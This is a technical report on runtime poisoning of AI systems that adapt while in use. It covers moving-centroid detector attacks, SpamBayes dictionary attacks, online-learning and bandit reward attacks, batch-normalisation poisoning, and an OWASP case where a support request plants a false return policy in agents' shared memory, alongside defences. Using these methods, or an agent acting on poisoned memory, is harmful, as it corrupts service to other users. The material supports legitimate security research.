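# Runtime model poisoning: attacks on AI systems that keep changing while in use

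## What runtime poisoning is and which parts of a deployed system can change

Runtime model poisoning is an attack on AI systems that keep changing after release. The attacker sends the system ordinary inputs, such as images, messages, ratings or support requests, chosen so that the system's own process for learning or remembering makes it worse. The system then mishandles later inputs, which often come from other people.

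Many deployed systems cannot be poisoned at runtime because they do not change while in use. A company trains a model, and the same fixed file answers every request until the company replaces it. Other systems are designed to change. A spam filter learns from the messages that users report, a recognition model adjusts to fog, and an assistant keeps notes on a customer and reads them again a week later. Engineers build systems this way because the data a model meets in use rarely matches its training data, a problem that researchers call distribution shift. For example, a model trained on neatly cropped photographs does worse on pictures from a roadside camera. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) lists autonomous driving and medical diagnosis among the fields where self-adjusting models are already in use.

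### The two formulas

Two formulas describe a system of this kind:

$$y_t = f(x_t; s_t)$$

$$s_{t+1} = U(s_t, x_t)$$

The subscript $t$ numbers the inputs in order of arrival. The input at step $t$ is $x_t$, and the system's answer to it is $y_t$. The procedure $f$ turns an input into an answer. The state $s_t$ is everything in the deployed system that an input can change and that affects later outputs, such as statistics, weights, thresholds, and stored memories. The update rule $U$ computes the next state from the present state and the new input.

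A frozen system has no update rule $U$, so its state at the thousandth input is the same as at the first, and an attacker's inputs cannot poison it. A poisoned input is one designed to change the state harmfully. The system may answer that input correctly, and the harm comes afterwards because every later state is derived from the one the input altered.

Suppose a monitor keeps a running average of some measurement and updates it to nine tenths of the old average plus one tenth of the new value. If the average is 100, a single input of 150 raises it to 105. After ten more inputs of 100, the average falls to about 101.7, so most of the attack's effect is gone. If the monitor instead stores the highest value it has received, the same input of 150 keeps the stored value at 150 or above permanently. The attacker's input is the same in both cases, and only the update rule $U$ differs.

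Real systems can differ from these formulas in small ways. The update rule may use more than the input, such as a user's rating of the answer, or it may run once a week on a batch of stored inputs. The update can also come before the answer. In test-time training (TTT), one of the methods that Cong and colleagues attack, the system adjusts itself to an input and then answers that input with the adjusted model, so $s_{t+1}$ replaces $s_t$ in the first formula.

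The state belongs to the whole system, not just the model. An AI agent (a language model that can use tools and carry out tasks) may have fixed weights and still write notes to a file that it reads in later sessions. An attacker can poison such an agent because it has an update rule.

### Weights, gradients and batches

A neural network turns an input into an answer through layers of arithmetic, and the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are its weights. To train the network, developers define a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The gradient of the loss tells, for each weight, how quickly the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. A training step then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

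$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its gradient and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which scales the step. The operator sets the learning rate, but the gradient depends on the input, which the attacker can influence.

Ordinary training compares a model's output with a correct label that a person supplied. A system in use rarely has such a label, so test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained model to unlabelled inputs during use, needs a substitute. One common substitute is the pseudo-label, the model's own prediction treated as the correct answer. TTT instead rotates each incoming image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trains part of the network to identify the rotation. In both cases, nobody outside the system checks the training signal, so whoever supplies the image also indirectly determines what the network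 learns from it.

Online learning is training that continues as data arrive, one example or one small group at a time. A batch is a group of inputs that the model processes together. Batches matter to security because the model's answer for one person's image can depend on the other images in the batch. Many networks contain layers that rescale their activations (the intermediate values passing through the network) using a mean and a variance, called the normalisation statistics, and this dependence arises when the system computes those statistics from the current batch.

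### Where runtime poisoning borders on other attacks

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters one input so that the model misjudges it. Usually the attacker searches the images within a small distance of the original for the one with the highest loss, while the model's weights stay fixed. The attack doesn't change the model's state, so the next user gets the same service as before. Evasion and runtime poisoning can share tools. Cong and colleagues generate their poisoned images with a technique that other researchers developed for evasion, then feed them to a model that learns from its inputs.

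An attacker who poisons the original training data tampers with it before the model is trained. The developers train on it without noticing, and the finished model carries the fault into use. Cong and colleagues argue that poisoning a model at test time is harder, for several reasons. An adapting model typically learns from each input once, whereas training usually passes over the same examples many times. Adaptation methods also often adjust only some of the weights, rather than all of them as training does, so that the model does not forget its original task. The model learns from honest inputs too, which partly undoes the attacker's work, and sending a large number of queries would attract attention. But the attacker no longer needs access to the training data.

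This argument is based on how the methods work, and it does not show that the attack is impractical. The same researchers used ten poisoned images to cut one adapting classifier's performance from 76.20% to 41.83%. The argument also applies much better to adapting classifiers than to agents with a memory, because a false note in a memory file persists without being repeated, and adding true notes does not correct it.

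The third related attack is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in text that a language model reads, and the model follows them. If the instructions are in a web page and the agent keeps nothing from that page after the session, the attack ends with the session. An attack that changes only the text of the current conversation is usually counted as prompt injection, because that text doesn't carry over to later sessions or other users. Strictly, though, the text is also a kind of state, since it shapes the answers that follow.

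That distinction no longer holds once the agent saves something. *Runtime conventional security threats*, a chapter of the online AI Exchange guide published by the software security nonprofit OWASP, draws the line here. It classes hostile text in the active session as prompt injection "unless the session writes poisoned content onward". Once the text enters a long-term memory or a knowledge base, OWASP calls it persistent memory poisoning, and adds that "a compromised write is a future read attack". A further category, cross-session state persistence, covers hostile content that survives into the next session through shared memory or other state channels, even if the attack began as a plain injection.

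OWASP illustrates the danger with an invented case. A company runs several customer-support agents that share one store of product knowledge. Without breaking into anything, an attacker submits a support request containing a made-up return policy. An agent summarises the request and saves the summary in the shared store. Other agents then quote the false policy to other customers until somebody finds the entry and deletes it. In the formulas, the support request is $x_t$, saving the summary is $U$, and the false policy is part of $s_{t+1}$.

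Retraining also makes runtime poisoning hard to separate from training-data poisoning. In its catalogue of AI risks, Google defines data poisoning as altering the data sources used in "training or retraining", and its description includes tampering before the data enter the system. A firm that collects users' corrections every day and retrains every Sunday is open to an attack that is both data poisoning by this definition and runtime poisoning with an update rule that runs once a week.

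Some systems update on each input but then discard the changes. The offline variant of TTT returns to its original weights before each new input, so an attacker can disturb only the answer to their own image. Cong and colleagues concentrate on the online variant, which keeps its changes, because earlier work had found that it performs much better. Operators therefore often have a performance reason to keep the changes, even though doing so makes poisoning possible.

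### How OWASP uses the term

OWASP has used the term "runtime model poisoning" for a different kind of attack from the ones in this report. Its AI Exchange defines "direct runtime model poisoning" as changing a model's behaviour "by altering the parameters within the live system itself". The entry also covers tampering with the model's input or output logic, the software that carries requests in and answers out. An older table of contents for OWASP's guide listed the same subject as "Runtime model poisoning".

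The attacker in that entry is an intruder who gains access to stored parameters or intercepts the connection between the user and the model. The remedies are ordinary computer security measures: access control, encryption, and checksums, which show whether a file has changed. A simple checksum does little against poisoning through inputs, because the weights of a self-adjusting model are supposed to change and a harmful update goes through the same authorised procedure as a useful one.

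OWASP explains what it means by "direct" in the neighbouring entry on stolen models, where a direct leak means breaking into the live system and copying the parameters, as opposed to reconstructing the model through normal use. The guide covers theft through normal use under *Input threats*, which also includes evasion, prompt injection, data extraction, model exfiltration and resource exhaustion. That section has no matching heading for poisoning through normal use.

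OWASP puts manipulated memory and retrieved documents under another heading, augmentation data manipulation. Augmentation data are whatever the system adds to a prompt before the model processes it. OWASP formally describes this threat as a conventional attack on data in storage or in transit, but the category is wider in practice. In the example of the false return policy, the customer only writes to support.

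A separate OWASP project, the AI Testing Guide, includes test AITG-MOD-02, "Testing for Runtime Model Poisoning". Version 1.0 of the guide came out in November 2025, according to Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*. OWASP's project files list separate tests for evasion attacks, poisoned training sets and, under infrastructure, the poisoning of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model).

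In this report, runtime poisoning means harmful change to a system made through inputs it accepts in normal operation. This includes manipulating memories and retrieval stores through such inputs, but not breaking into a server and overwriting the weights.

### What attackers want and what they know

An untargeted attack is meant to make the system worse in general, while a targeted attack is meant to cause a particular outcome, such as the misreading of one class of images, without affecting its other behavior. A backdoor is a targeted attack in which the system misbehaves only when an input contains a certain trigger. Cong and colleagues study untargeted attacks. The false return policy is a targeted attack, and it would be harder to notice because the support agents would still answer every other question correctly.

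Attackers can have three levels of knowledge about a model. A white-box attacker has the current weights and can compute gradients from them. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the type of model or the kind of data used to train it. A black-box attacker can only send inputs. In a changing system, white-box knowledge can become outdated because other users' inputs may change the weights after an attacker copies them.

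Some attacks are hard to classify. Cong and colleagues assume an attacker who can send images but sees neither the weights nor the model's answers, which is less access than most black-box attackers get. But this attacker also knows roughly what the training data looked like, and uses that knowledge to build a surrogate model, a stand-in on which to prepare the poisoned images. That makes the attack grey-box by the definitions above. How realistic it is depends on how easily an outsider can find similar data, which is simple for traffic signs and much harder for a hospital's scans.

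### The changeable parts

The table lists the parts of a deployed system that inputs commonly change. A detector's centre is the value it treats as typical, and its threshold is the distance from the centre at which it raises an alarm. Retrieval selects stored items, usually by their similarity to the current request, and adds them to the model's input.

| Part | Who can write to it | How far one input moves it | How long the change lasts | Whom it affects |
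|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector thresholds and centres | Anyone whose traffic the detector learns from | Usually a fraction of the distance between the input and the centre | Until later traffic pulls the value back or the operator resets it | Everyone whose traffic the detector judges |
| Normalisation statistics | Anyone whose input enters the batch or the running average | In proportion to its weight in the batch or the average | One batch if the system computes them afresh each time; longer with a running average | Others in the same batch, and later users if the average carries over |
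| Weights | Anyone whose input triggers an update | By the learning rate times the gradient, usually a small step | Until later updates undo it or the operator restores an earlier copy | Every later user of that copy of the model |
| Feedback data | Any user who can rate, report or correct | Not at all until retraining, then according to its influence on the new weights | As long as the record stays in the data set, and in the trained weights after its deletion | Users of the next version |
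| Agent memory | The user, and often the author of any page, email or file that the agent reads | By a whole entry at once | Until the entry expires or someone deletes it | Usually one user, and whoever the agent deals with on that user's behalf |
| Shared retrieval stores | Anyone who can submit a document or get an agent to save one | By a whole entry, which matters only when retrieval selects it | Until someone finds and removes the entry | Every user or agent whose request brings it up |

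The first three parts are numbers, and the system blends each new input into them. In most designs, one input therefore changes little, so an attacker has to send several or find one with an unusually large effect. Once the input has been blended in, nobody can locate the poison in the weights. In a memory or retrieval store, a single entry can do all the damage, but it remains a separate record that a person could read and delete if they knew to look for it. Feedback data begin as separate records and are later trained into the weights, so deleting a bad rating after retraining does not undo its effect on the model that has already learned from it.

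The last column depends heavily on how the operator divides up the state. If each customer has a private copy of the adapted weights, a poisoned update harms only the customer who sent it. If the company in OWASP's example had kept a separate store for each customer, the invented return policy would have come back only to the customer who invented it. But the agents could not have used what they learned from one customer to help another.

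## Filters, anomaly detectors and recommenders that learn from their own traffic

One of the simplest systems that an attacker can poison at runtime is an anomaly detector whose state is a single point. The detector represents each item, such as a web request, as a list of numbers that gives its position in space. It accepts items within a fixed radius $r$ of a centre, which is the average position of the items it has already accepted, and recomputes the centre after each one. Network operators use detectors like this to catch new kinds of attack, because setting one up takes only examples of normal traffic.

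Suppose an attacker's malicious request lies outside the radius. The detector would reject it, and the attempt wouldn't move the centre, since the detector learns only from requests it accepts. So the attacker first sends harmless requests just inside the edge, on the side nearest the malicious one. Each pulls the centre slightly in that direction, and the accepted region moves with it. The next harmless request can then lie slightly further out, and eventually the malicious request falls inside the region.

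### How fast the centre moves

The speed depends on the update rule. Suppose the detector starts with $n$ honest points and keeps every point it accepts. The first poisoned point lies at distance $r$ from the centre and becomes one of $n+1$ points in the average, so it moves the centre by $r/(n+1)$. The next moves it by $r/(n+2)$. After $k$ poisoned points the total shift is

$$r\left(\frac{1}{n+1}+\frac{1}{n+2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n+k}\right)\approx r\ln\frac{n+k}{n}$$

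If the detector instead gives every new point the same weight, $1/n$, each poisoned point moves the centre by $r/n$ and the total shift is $kr/n$.

With $n=100$, a shift of three radii under the first rule requires $\ln\frac{100+k}{100}=3$. That gives $100+k=100e^3\approx 2{,}009$, so the attacker needs about 1,900 poisoned points, compared with 300 when the weights are fixed.

| Shift of the centre | Poisoned points if the detector keeps everything | Poisoned points if each has weight 1/100 |
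|---|---|---|
| 0.2 radii | 22 | 20 |
| 1 radius | 172 | 100 |
| 3 radii | 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 radii | 14,741 | 500 |

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2012) proved both growth rates and showed that no other choice of points moves the centre faster. They credit the logarithmic result to earlier work by Nelson and Joseph, who found it reassuring because the attacker's effort grows exponentially with the distance the centre moves. Kloft and Laskov were less reassured because a detector that has averaged a million points barely responds to any new point. It therefore cannot follow legitimate changes in traffic, which is the purpose of updating it.

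A detector that keeps adapting has to discard old points as new ones arrive. Kloft and Laskov compared several rules for choosing which point to drop: the oldest, a random one, the one nearest to the new point, or an imaginary point at the current average, which is equivalent to the fixed-weight rule above. In simulations of the nearest-point rule with 100 stored points, the centre moved in proportion to the number of poisoned points, and it moved faster when each point had more coordinates. With many coordinates, this rule did worse than the fixed-weight one, although it looks safest because it keeps the stored points varied. A larger $n$ slows the attacker under all these rules, but it slows adaptation to legitimate data by the same factor.

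### When honest traffic pulls the centre back

So far the attacker has supplied all the traffic. In practice honest users send requests too, and theirs pull the centre back. Let $\nu$ be the attacker's share of the traffic and $D$ the shift so far, measured in radii. Under the fixed-weight rule, a poisoned point adds $1/n$ to $D$. An honest point lies on average at the original centre, so it subtracts $D/n$. The average change per input is therefore

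$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)D}{n}$$

This reaches zero at $D=\nu/(1-\nu)$, so on average the centre moves no further, however long the attacker continues. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move it by about 0.05 radii, and one with half the traffic can move it by one radius. The three-radius shift that took 300 points in the earlier example now requires 75% of all traffic.

Kloft and Laskov derived this limit under two assumptions that the attack or ordinary changes in traffic can break. The first is that the detector accepts all honest traffic. As the centre moves, some honest requests fall outside the radius and are rejected, so they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore had the operator stop the updates and restore a safe state if the detector rejects more than a set share of honest requests. If that share is low, the limit stays almost the same. The second assumption is that honest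 traffic remains centred where it began. The limit does not cover an attacker who pushes in the direction in which traffic is already drifting.

Kloft and Laskov tested the theory on ten days of web requests recorded at a Fraunhofer research institute, together with 69 attack samples from 20 exploits (inputs that make a vulnerable program run an intruder's code). The exploits lay close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the boundary. By the formula, an attacker would need between 5.5% of the traffic, for the nearest exploit, and 15.2%, for the most distant, to get them accepted. Kloft and Laskov simulated both cases. For the nearest exploit, the attack succeeded with 6% of the traffic and failed with 4.5%. For the most distant, it succeeded with 16% and failed with 14%.

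These distances also weaken the case for keeping every point. By the two formulas above, an attacker who fully controls the traffic to a detector with 1,000 stored points needs 179 poisoned requests to reach the most distant exploit under fixed weights, and 196 if the detector keeps every point. Because of the logarithm, keeping every point protects against large shifts, but these exploits needed only small ones. Supplying 5% of the traffic takes a great many requests on a busy public server, as Kloft and Laskov point out, but could take only a handful an hour on a quiet internal one.

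In the experiment, they measured false alarms on 500 requests they knew to be innocent and found that a limit of 0.5% would not disrupt normal operation. Their safeguard is harder to run in practice, because an operator needs a similar trusted sample or has to hold back incoming data long enough (they suggest 24 hours, for example) to estimate the rate before the detector learns from it.

### SpamBayes and the dictionary attack

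Spam filters gave researchers an early chance to test poisoning attacks on software that people used. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, such as weekly, on all the mail its staff receive.

SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0 and 1. Before some smoothing, the score is

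$$\frac{s}{s+h}$$

where $s$ is the share of spam messages that contain the word and $h$ the share of legitimate messages that contain it. The filter combines the scores of the most telling words in a message, at most 150 of them, into a score for the whole message. By default it delivers messages up to 0.15 as legitimate, labels those above 0.9 as spam and marks the rest "unsure".

An attacker can exploit this by sending spam full of ordinary words. Suppose a company trains on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. Its score is $0.001/(0.001+0.01)$, or about 0.09. The attacker then sends 101 messages containing the word, and the staff mark them as spam. Now 106 of 5,101 spam messages contain "invoice", and its score rises to about 0.68. The filter becomes more likely to treat real invoices as spam,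 even though every message was labelled correctly.

In the dictionary attack, each message contains a huge word list. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most common words on Usenet, an old system of internet discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included slang and common misspellings. The ordinary mail came from a public collection of 92,189 messages, largely from the energy company Enron's archive. When attack messages made up 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail.

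The 1% figure is a share of messages, and the attack messages were extremely long. At 2%, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail combined. If a filter limited how many words it learned from a single message, the attacker would have to send many more messages.

A focused attack needs less text because it aims at one expected message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing names and phrases that the bid will probably include. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000 and assumed that the attacker could guess 30% of the words in the target. This changed how the filter classified 60% of 20 randomly chosen target messages. With 100 attack messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

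One of the two proposed defences, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests each message before the spam filter learns from it. RONI trains a small filter on 20 messages, trains another on the same 20 plus the candidate, and compares their mistakes on 50 further messages. It repeats this with five random samples and discards the candidate if adding it does too much damage. In the trial, RONI caught every dictionary message and wrongly discarded none of 120 ordinary spam messages. The margin was fairly clear, as a dictionary message reduced the number of legitimate messages classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, and an ordinary spam message by at most 4.4. But RONI couldn't pick out focused attacks, because they harm the filter's handling of a message that hasn't arrived yet, which a test on old mail doesn't reveal.

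The second defence recalculates the thresholds from the data after each retraining, on the assumption that an attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together. It stopped the filter from labelling legitimate mail as spam, but it also put almost all spam into the "unsure" category, even when the attacker supplied only 1% of the training messages. A user who has to check all of that mail by hand gains little from the filter.

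Nelson and colleagues also noted that SpamAssassin, another widely used filter, bases only part of its verdict on learned scores. The same poisoned words would affect only that part, so the 36% figure is not a general rate for spam filters.

### Teaching a network monitor a false pattern

Besides changing where a detector expects traffic to be, as in the moving-centre attack, an attacker can change how much variation it expects. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied this kind of attack on a network monitor that uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method for finding the directions in which data vary most. Such a monitor treats variation along these directions as normal and raises an alarm when too much of the traffic lies outside them.

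An attacker can exploit that design before the real attack by sending bursts of junk traffic along one route while the monitor is collecting data. Traffic on that route then varies more, and the next fitted model may include the route among its normal directions. A later flood along the same route then leaves less unexplained traffic and may raise no alarm. Large bursts have a disproportionate effect because variance squares each deviation, so one swing of 10 units counts as much as a hundred swings of 1 unit.

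Rubinstein and colleagues evaluated poisoning techniques against the PCA monitor and developed a defence for it. The monitor's weakness suggests that a defence has to limit how much any extreme measurement can contribute to the estimate of normal variation. However, a genuine new pattern, such as a nightly backup on a new route, then also takes longer to count as normal.

*Adversarial Anomaly Detection* covers three detectors that use neither a single centre nor PCA. DBSCAN and LOF assess a point by how crowded its neighbourhood is, while the one-class support vector machine learns a boundary around normal data. For each detector, the paper estimates the smallest number of poisoned samples an attacker would be expected to need and compares the estimate with the number actually needed on standard test data. An operator can use such an estimate before deployment, much as they can use $\nu/(1-\nu)$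 for the moving centre.

### Poisoning online gradient descent

A classifier that learns by gradient descent has many weights instead of one centre, and the effect of a poisoned example is harder to calculate because it passes through every later update. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, calculated it with the chain rule. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ updates and $F$ the attacker's measure of harm, such as the error rate. The influence of an earlier example $x_i$ is

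$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta_t}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_t}{\partial \theta_{t-1}}\cdots\frac{\partial \theta_{i+2}}{\partial \theta_{i+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial \theta_{i+1}}{\partial x_i}$$

The last factor gives the immediate effect of the example on the weights. The middle factors carry that effect through the later updates, and the first factor converts the final change in the weights into harm. The attacker adjusts the example in the direction that increases $F$, recalculates and repeats.

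Wang and Chaudhuri let the attacker change a limited number of examples in a stream of 400, and kept every value within a fixed range so that one very large example could not cause all the damage. They tested simple two-class problems, including detecting spam and telling a handwritten 1 from a 7. On every data set except an artificial one, their attacks did more damage than flipping labels or a method that ignored the order of the stream.

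The best time to attack depended on the learning rate and the attacker's goal. If the learning rate was constant or fell slowly and only the final classifier mattered, the strongest attacks changed examples near the end of the stream. If the classifier was in use throughout, they tended to change early examples, because an early error does harm for longer. Classifiers whose learning rate fell quickly were the most vulnerable, and the strongest attacks on them concentrated on the beginning of the stream for both goals.

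A falling learning rate protects a system only if the operator controls the early data, which explains the apparent conflict with the moving-centre result. There, giving later points less weight slowed the attacker down because the detector that keeps everything had already averaged $n$ honest points before the attack began. Wang and Chaudhuri's attacker can choose any position in the stream, including the first few, where a quickly falling rate is at its highest.

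They suggested using the average of the weights from the second half of the stream so far, so that no small group of examples dominates, but they did not test this remedy. A later paper, *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2019), examined four standard defences and derived conditions under which each permits or resists rapid poisoning. Against a weaker and more realistic attacker, the outcome depended on how easy the learning problem was, so a defence that works on one task may fail on a harder one.

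### Planning an attack without knowing the future

Wang and Chaudhuri assume that the attacker sees the whole data stream in advance, which nobody attacking a live system can do. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) removes this assumption by treating the attack as a control problem, in which the attacker chooses each action without knowing what data will arrive next.

Their attacker knows the update rule, the starting model and the data so far. As each item arrives, the attacker may alter it before the system learns from it. The cost of a step is

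$$\lambda\,g_{\text{nef}}(\theta_t)+g_{\text{per}}(z_t,a_t)$$

Here $g_{\text{nef}}$ measures how far the model still is from what the attacker wants, $g_{\text{per}}$ measures how much the attacker changed the true item $z_t$ to make the poisoned item $a_t$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The attacker tries to minimise the total over time, with later steps counting slightly less. To do so, the attacker uses past data to guess what might arrive next, plans a series of changes, makes only the first, and plans again when the next real item arrives.

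In a small demonstration, the honest data formed two clusters around −1 and +1. The system's two centres started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them outward to −3 and +3 while the honest data pulled them inward. Over 500 steps, the total cost was 3,643 without an attack. An attacker who minimised only the cost of the current step reduced it to 3,372. The planning attacker reached 1,265, and a hypothetical attacker who knew all future data reached 1,256, less than 1% lower.

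The short-sighted attacker did badly because it always chose small changes, which took the least effort at each step but never moved the centres far enough. The planner put more effort into large changes early on and then needed only small ones to hold the centres in place. Against the moving-centre detector, however, the best plan is to take the largest available step every time, since any point inside the radius takes the attacker the same effort.

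Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern on ten real data sets. On the seven where the planner could look 80 steps ahead, it matched the attacker who knew the future, while the short-sighted attack barely improved on doing nothing. They also trained an attack by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score). This attack doesn't need the formula for the update rule, but it does need the current weights as an input, so it wouldn't work for somebody who can only send data. In both versions, the attacker can alter every item on its way to the system, so the honest traffic that protected Kloft and Laskov's detector gets through only if the attacker leaves it alone.

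### Recommenders that choose what they learn about

Another weakness of recommenders is that their choices determine what data they receive. Many use a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly picks one of several options, such as which news article to show. After each pick, it observes a reward, such as a click, and updates its estimate of that option's value, but it learns nothing about the options it didn't pick.

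Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who changes the rewards before they reach the algorithm. They attacked two common designs. The first, called $\epsilon$-greedy, usually picks the option with the highest average reward and occasionally picks one at random. The second, upper confidence bound (UCB), adds a bonus for uncertainty, and in the version they attacked it picks the option with the highest value of

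$$\hat\mu_i+3\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_i}}$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average reward of option $i$, $N_i$ the number of times the algorithm has picked it, $t$ the current round and $\sigma$ a measure of how noisy the rewards are.

An attacker who wants the algorithm to favour a poor option can lower the rewards of the alternatives. Once their average rewards fall below that of the attacker's option, the algorithm picks that option by itself, and the attacker needs to act only on the rare occasions when it tries something else. This takes far less interference than raising the poor option's rewards, which the attacker would have to do nearly every round.

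The $\epsilon$-greedy simulation had two options, and the algorithm picked at random with probability $1/t$ in round $t$. Over 10,000 rounds that gives roughly $\ln 10{,}000\approx 9$ random picks, about half of which go to the option the algorithm doesn't currently favor. Consistent with this, the algorithm picked the worse option in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 without an attack. UCB picked the worse option in all but 2 of ten million rounds under attack, whereas it picked that option in only 156 rounds without an attack. The total amount by which the attacker changed the rewards grew only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

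These numbers depend on the attacker being able to report a reward of any value. Suppose an article has averaged 0.6 clicks over 10 showings, and the attacker wants to lower that average to 0.4 at the next showing. The total over 11 showings would have to be 4.4, but it is already 6, so the attacker would have to report a reward of −1.6. Click counts can't be negative, so an attacker limited to real clicks could only erase them, which takes longer. Jun and colleagues acknowledge that applications where reward values are limited need a new analysis.

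Their attacker also sits between the users and the algorithm, with access to every choice and every reward, whereas an ordinary user who creates fake accounts controls only the clicks from those accounts. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) considers malicious users of this kind and studies bandit algorithms that make no statistical assumptions about rewards. Even these algorithms' guarantees apply only to the rewards they receive. If those rewards are false, an algorithm can perform well by its own records and still serve its users badly.

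*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) reduced the total change to the rewards needed to attack UCB to the order of $\sqrt{\log T}$ over $T$ rounds, and proved the first lower bound on the total change any such attack needs. Jun and colleagues had reached that rate only for an attacker who knows the number of rounds in advance. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (2020) considers an attacker who changes which option the system carries out instead of changing the rewards, so the algorithm credits the reward to the wrong option. This attack is harder because the attacker can't set the reward directly. The same paper mentions a multi-layered bandit algorithm that withstands false rewards as long as the total change to the rewards stays below a certain level.

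### What each attacker has to know

The attacks differ widely in how much access they require.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | What the attacker must be able to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a detector's centre (Kloft and Laskov) | The algorithm, the centre and the radius | Send items that the detector accepts |
| SpamBayes, dictionary attack (Nelson and colleagues) | The language of the victim's mail | Send mail that the victim uses for training |
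| SpamBayes, focused attack (Nelson and colleagues) | Some of the words in the target message | Send mail that the victim uses for training |
| Online gradient descent (Wang and Chaudhuri) | The entire stream in order, the algorithm, its settings and its defences | Alter a limited number of examples |
| Planned control (Zhang and colleagues) | The current model and past data, and in one version the update rule | Alter each item before the system learns from it |
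| Bandit rewards (Jun and colleagues) | The algorithm, the noise level, and each choice and its true reward | Alter rewards before the algorithm receives them |

Only the first three can be carried out entirely with inputs an ordinary outsider could send. Even the first needs a good estimate of the centre. Kloft and Laskov argue that an attacker can get one by recording similar traffic from the application the detector protects. This is plausible for a public website but less so for a bank's internal payments.

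The experiments behind these attacks date from 2008 to 2019, and none involved a commercial fraud detector, malware detector or recommender retraining on live data. The moving-centre formulas follow arithmetically from the update rule, so they apply to a detector built today if it uses the same rule. The measured rates carry over less reliably. A company that retrains a fraud model on millions of payments every night would have to find out what share of those payments an attacker could supply, and how many of the fraudulent ones would enter the training data labelled as honest.

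## Normalisation statistics: how one input changes the predictions for others

The moving-centre detector has only one average that an attacker can shift, but many image-recognition networks contain thousands. In a common form of test-time adaptation, the system recalculates all of them from each batch of images that arrive together. Unlike the detector, it does not reject images beyond a certain radius, so any image an attacker sends shifts the averages used to process the rest of the batch.

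### What batch normalisation does

Each layer of such a network produces a large number of activations, grouped into channels. One channel might respond to vertical edges and another to patches of red. Batch normalisation rescales each channel separately before the next layer uses it:

$$z'=\gamma\,\frac{z-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $z$ is an activation, and $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of its channel. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are weights learned in training. The training software keeps running averages of the means and variances. An ordinary deployed network always uses those averages, so its prediction for an image doesn't depend on the other images that arrive with it.

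Fixed statistics cause problems when conditions change. Suppose a channel had mean 0 in training, and fog lowers all its activations by 2. An activation that would have been 1 is now −1, and the next layer receives values unlike those it was trained on. If the system instead subtracts the mean of the foggy batch, which is −2, the activation is 1 again.

Test-time batch normalisation (TeBN) replaces the training statistics with those of the current batch. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) tested TeBN and five methods that build on it. The tests used CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and ImageNet-C, standard image collections with 15 kinds of added corruption, such as noise, blur and snow. Adaptation raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 10 on CIFAR-100-C and 12 on ImageNet-C. When the researchers made the methods go back to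 training statistics but still update their weights, accuracy dropped by roughly 15% to 50%, so an operator can't give up the batch statistics and keep the benefit.

### A poisoned batch, worked through

Take a batch of 200 images and, for simplicity, one activation per image in a given channel. The 190 benign activations have mean 0 and variance 1. The attacker's 10 images each produce an activation of 10. The batch mean is then

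$$\mu=\frac{190\times0+10\times10}{200}=0.5$$

and the variance is

$$\sigma^2=\frac{190\times1+10\times100}{200}-0.5^2=5.7$$

If we ignore $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$, a benign activation of 1 becomes $(1-0.5)/\sqrt{5.7}$, or about 0.21. Without the attack it would have stayed close to 1. The shifted mean alone would have reduced it to 0.5, and the inflated variance reduces it further to 0.21. An attacker who can produce activations of 20 instead of 10 raises the variance from 5.7 to about 20. A deep network repeats the calculation at every normalisation layer, and each layer passes its distorted values to the next.

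The median, the middle value when the activations are in order, moves much less. If the benign activations follow a bell curve, ten extra values at the top shift it from 0 to only about 0.07. The shift would be the same if the attacker's activations were 10,000, because the median depends on how many values lie on each side of it, not how far away they are.

Under TeBN, a malicious input affects only the predictions for its own batch. An operator who never mixes customers in a batch therefore limits the damage to the attacker's own results, but when a customer sends only a few images, the normalisation statistics computed from them are unreliable.

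### Damage that outlasts the batch

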